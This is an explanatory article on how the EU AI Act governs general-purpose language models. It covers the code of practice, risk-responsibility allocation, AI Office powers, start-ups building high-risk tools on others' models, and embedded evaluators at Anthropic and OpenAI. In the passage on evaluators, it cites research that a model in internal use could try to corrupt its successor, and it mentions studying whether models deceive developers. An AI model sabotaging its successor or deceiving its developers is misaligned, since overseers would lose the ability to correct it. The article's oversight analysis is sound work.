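EU law has no procedure by which an authority or notified body can certify a large language model as safe. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, but does not require a model to pass an assessment before release. Conformity assessment and the CE marking apply to high-risk AI systems, which do not include models on their own.

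There is also a technical reason. A robot's safety camera has one task, so a tester can define the conditions it must handle. A language model can write a poem, screen a job applicant or help someone attack a computer network, and what counts as a failure differs in each case. The Act therefore regulates specific uses through its rules for high-risk systems. This approach works less well for companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model.

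### What model providers have to do

Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Engineers usually estimate this number by multiplying the model's parameters by the tokens (word fragments) in its training data, then by six, so a model with 100 billion parameters reaches the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The provider must notify the Commission of such a model but does not need permission to release it.

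A code of practice from July 2025 explains how providers can meet these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is only for those with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety and security chapter worked on it for nine months, according to the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*.

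Under the safety and security chapter, a provider writes a framework for managing systemic risks. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, just as providers of high-risk systems set their own accuracy thresholds. For each model, it examines four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It compares the results with its criteria, adds safeguards where necessary, and sends the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model.

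### Why the code is weaker than a standard

The European Commission has endorsed the code and describes such codes as practical tools similar to harmonised standards, but only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The preamble to the European Union's July 2026 amendment states that codes have "limited legal effect", and a passage of the code reproduced by the Future of Life Institute says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

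A provider that follows the code can cite it to show compliance, but may still have to convince the AI Office that its tests were good enough. Muller and Teilhard De Chardin's *GPAI Code of Practice* mentions fewer audits and easier information requests as potential advantages of signing. A provider that does not sign has to show compliance in another way.

The Act also allows harmonised standards for models, but by October 2026 the European Commission had not requested any. Even if a standard took only the four years the Commission hopes for, one requested in December 2026 would not be ready until late 2030. A code is much faster to write and revise, which matters for models that companies replace every few months. The code is a sensible first step, but it leaves providers without the legal certainty that makers of other products can get from harmonised standards.

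### A commitment that still needs interpretation

Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires the provider to assign four responsibilities. Roughly, risk owners manage the risk in their daily work, others support and monitor them, an assurance function checks whether the whole process works, and an oversight body supervises it all.

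Small providers can find it hard to have safeguards checked by someone who did not design them. If the head of safety designs the filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks and also tells the board whether they work, they are checking their own work, but a small company may have nobody else who understands the filters.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. The study interprets the measure from its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist. The checklist should help, but it came out more than a year after the code and almost three months after enforcement began, and it cannot settle what a court would accept.

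### What the AI Office can enforce

Only the Commission, through the AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models and order recalls started on 2 August 2026. It can also fine a model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

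The AI Office can therefore take an unsafe model off the market, but a model that stays on the market may not have passed any check, and the Office may never have examined it. A company that advertises its model as "AI Act certified" would be claiming a certification that does not exist.

### Building a high-risk system on someone else's model

Suppose a start-up builds an applicant-ranking tool on a large language model that runs on another company's servers. The start-up sends each CV to the model and gets a score back, but it cannot see the model's parameters or training data. The start-up is still the provider of a high-risk system, so it must meet all the requirements for the tool and carry out the conformity assessment itself.

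The start-up can show a good deal by testing the tool from outside, without seeing inside the model. To look for age discrimination, it could submit 1,000 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's date of birth. If the scores differ in 200 pairs, an unbiased tool would favour the younger applicant in about 100 of them. If the younger applicant scores higher in 130, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the start-up can correct the tool or decide not to sell it.

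The start-up could also use the model only to extract qualifications and work experience from each CV, then calculate the score with a formula that a recruiter can read. Extraction has a right answer, so the start-up can count the errors. The model might still miss foreign qualifications more often than local ones, but that is much easier to find and correct than an unexplained low score.

The start-up has two main legal routes to information from the model's provider:

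- **The model rules.** The provider must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, including general information on the training data. Under the code, it normally has to answer justified requests for more within 14 days.
- **The rules on suppliers.** The start-up can rely on the written agreement that Article 25(4) requires between a provider and its suppliers.

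The second route is potentially stronger, but the Act does not list what such an agreement must contain. The amendment's more specific duties apply when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, not when someone supplies a model. A start-up with 20 employees is unlikely to get much more than a large model provider's standard terms. The model provider can also protect its trade secrets and forbid high-risk uses.

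An open model solves only part of the problem. The start-up can download the parameters and keep them unchanged, but it may still know little about the training data. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to give documentation to companies that build on them, unless the model has systemic risk. Article 25(4) still requires a written agreement, even though the model's developer may not know that the start-up exists.

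| Subject | What the start-up can establish | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | General description from the model provider | Whether the data favoured some groups, or contained the start-up's test CVs |
| Accuracy and bias | Results on its own test CVs | Behaviour on rare CVs unlike those in the tests |
| Reasons for a score | Which changes to a CV alter the score | How the model arrived at it |
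| Systemic risk tests | Whatever the model provider publishes | The full report to the AI Office |
| Updates | Whether its own test results change | What the model provider changed |

Updates are a particular problem because the provider may retrain the model without the start-up's involvement. Suppose the tool judges 900 of 1,000 test applications correctly before and after an update. Its accuracy is still 90%, but it may have corrected 40 old mistakes and made 40 new ones. If the new mistakes mostly affect older applicants, the update has made the tool discriminatory. The start-up should therefore compare individual results, as well as averages, before and after each update. It should also try to get a contract that fixes the model version or at least requires notice of changes.

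It is also unclear how the Act's data rules apply to the tool. Article 10 sets quality criteria for training data, but if a system is developed without training a model, the criteria apply only to the test data. The start-up could argue that it has trained nothing, but an authority could reply that the tool depends on a trained model, whoever trained it. The first reading leaves the most important data outside the start-up's assessment, while the second may require evidence that the start-up cannot get. The Act does not resolve this, although lawmakers clearly expected the situation, since the technical documentation must describe any pre-trained components from other companies.

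A notified body assessing a biometric system has the same difficulty, because its client cannot hand over parameters it does not have. The client would need to secure access to them in its contract with the model's provider. If the provider gives too little information, a company building on the model can complain to the AI Office, though this may take too long to help with a planned launch.

### When the Commission becomes responsible for an assessment

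The Commission has a role before the sale of some systems built on general-purpose models. The July 2026 amendment makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor of a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. The office also supervises AI systems that are, or are part of, very large online platforms or search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

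As exceptions to the first case, national authorities keep responsibility for AI in critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and products covered by Annex I, and for certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

The AI Office is also responsible for any third-party assessment of the high-risk systems it supervises, which matters mainly for biometric systems. The table shows who would be responsible while the harmonised standards for biometric systems are missing, assuming no system is part of a very large platform.

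| System | Supervisor | Assessor before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant-ranking tool from a start-up that uses another company's model | National authority | The start-up |
| The same tool from the model's developer | AI Office | The developer |
| Emotion recognition for a gallery from a start-up that uses another company's model | National authority | Notified body chosen by the start-up |
| The same system from the model's developer | AI Office | Notified body acting for the Commission |
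| Tumour detection program from the model's developer | National authority | Notified body for medical devices |

The Commission can immediately take the assessment away from a notified body that does it badly, so the Commission has more control than a national authority has over an ordinary assessment. But the assessment covers the emotion recognition system, not the model it is built on. If the same developer sells the model to 1,000 other companies, none of them can use the result as a certificate for the model.

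### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 two American developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started receiving "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Both companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an American pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

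The EU's code also requires providers to have independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, except in some cases, such as when the provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI go further in some respects, because they can examine how a company develops and uses a model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version comes too late for some of the worst risks. For instance, a model still in internal use could try to corrupt its successor. A conventional certificate issued just before sale would also come too late for these risks.

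The table compares a notified body with METR at Anthropic and with Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that published its terms with OpenAI in detail.

| | Notified body | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Usually the provider, from bodies that a member state has designated | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| What it may see | Documentation, data and, as a last resort, the model's parameters | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents |
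| What it may publish | Its assessment report normally stays confidential | Its own findings, with some redactions | Its own findings on released models, with some redactions |
| Whether it can stop a release | Yes, by refusing a certificate the provider needs | No | No |

METR's six researchers have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report that quotes Anthropic's terms. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

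OpenAI's terms are stricter, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. During the six-week pilot, Transluce can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders can learn least about. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings.

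Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one of the conditions, which bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise.

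Redactions can make even a published assessment hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment, a much broader right than the one Anthropic described in October. METR could share its main conclusions and describe the important redactions, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence.

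Still, METR has used its freedom to disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. If a notified body disagreed with its client in this way, the public would not normally find out, but the body could withhold the certificate until the client resolved the problem. METR can only publish its view and hope that Anthropic, its customers or the authorities act on it.

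Independence also works differently. A provider pays its notified body, but the body is not allowed to give it design advice. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, will mainly give its findings to OpenAI's researchers so that they can improve the models. This may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to certification.

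Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. The start-up with the applicant-ranking tool could cite a published evaluation of its model as background evidence, but would still have to test the tool on its own applicants.
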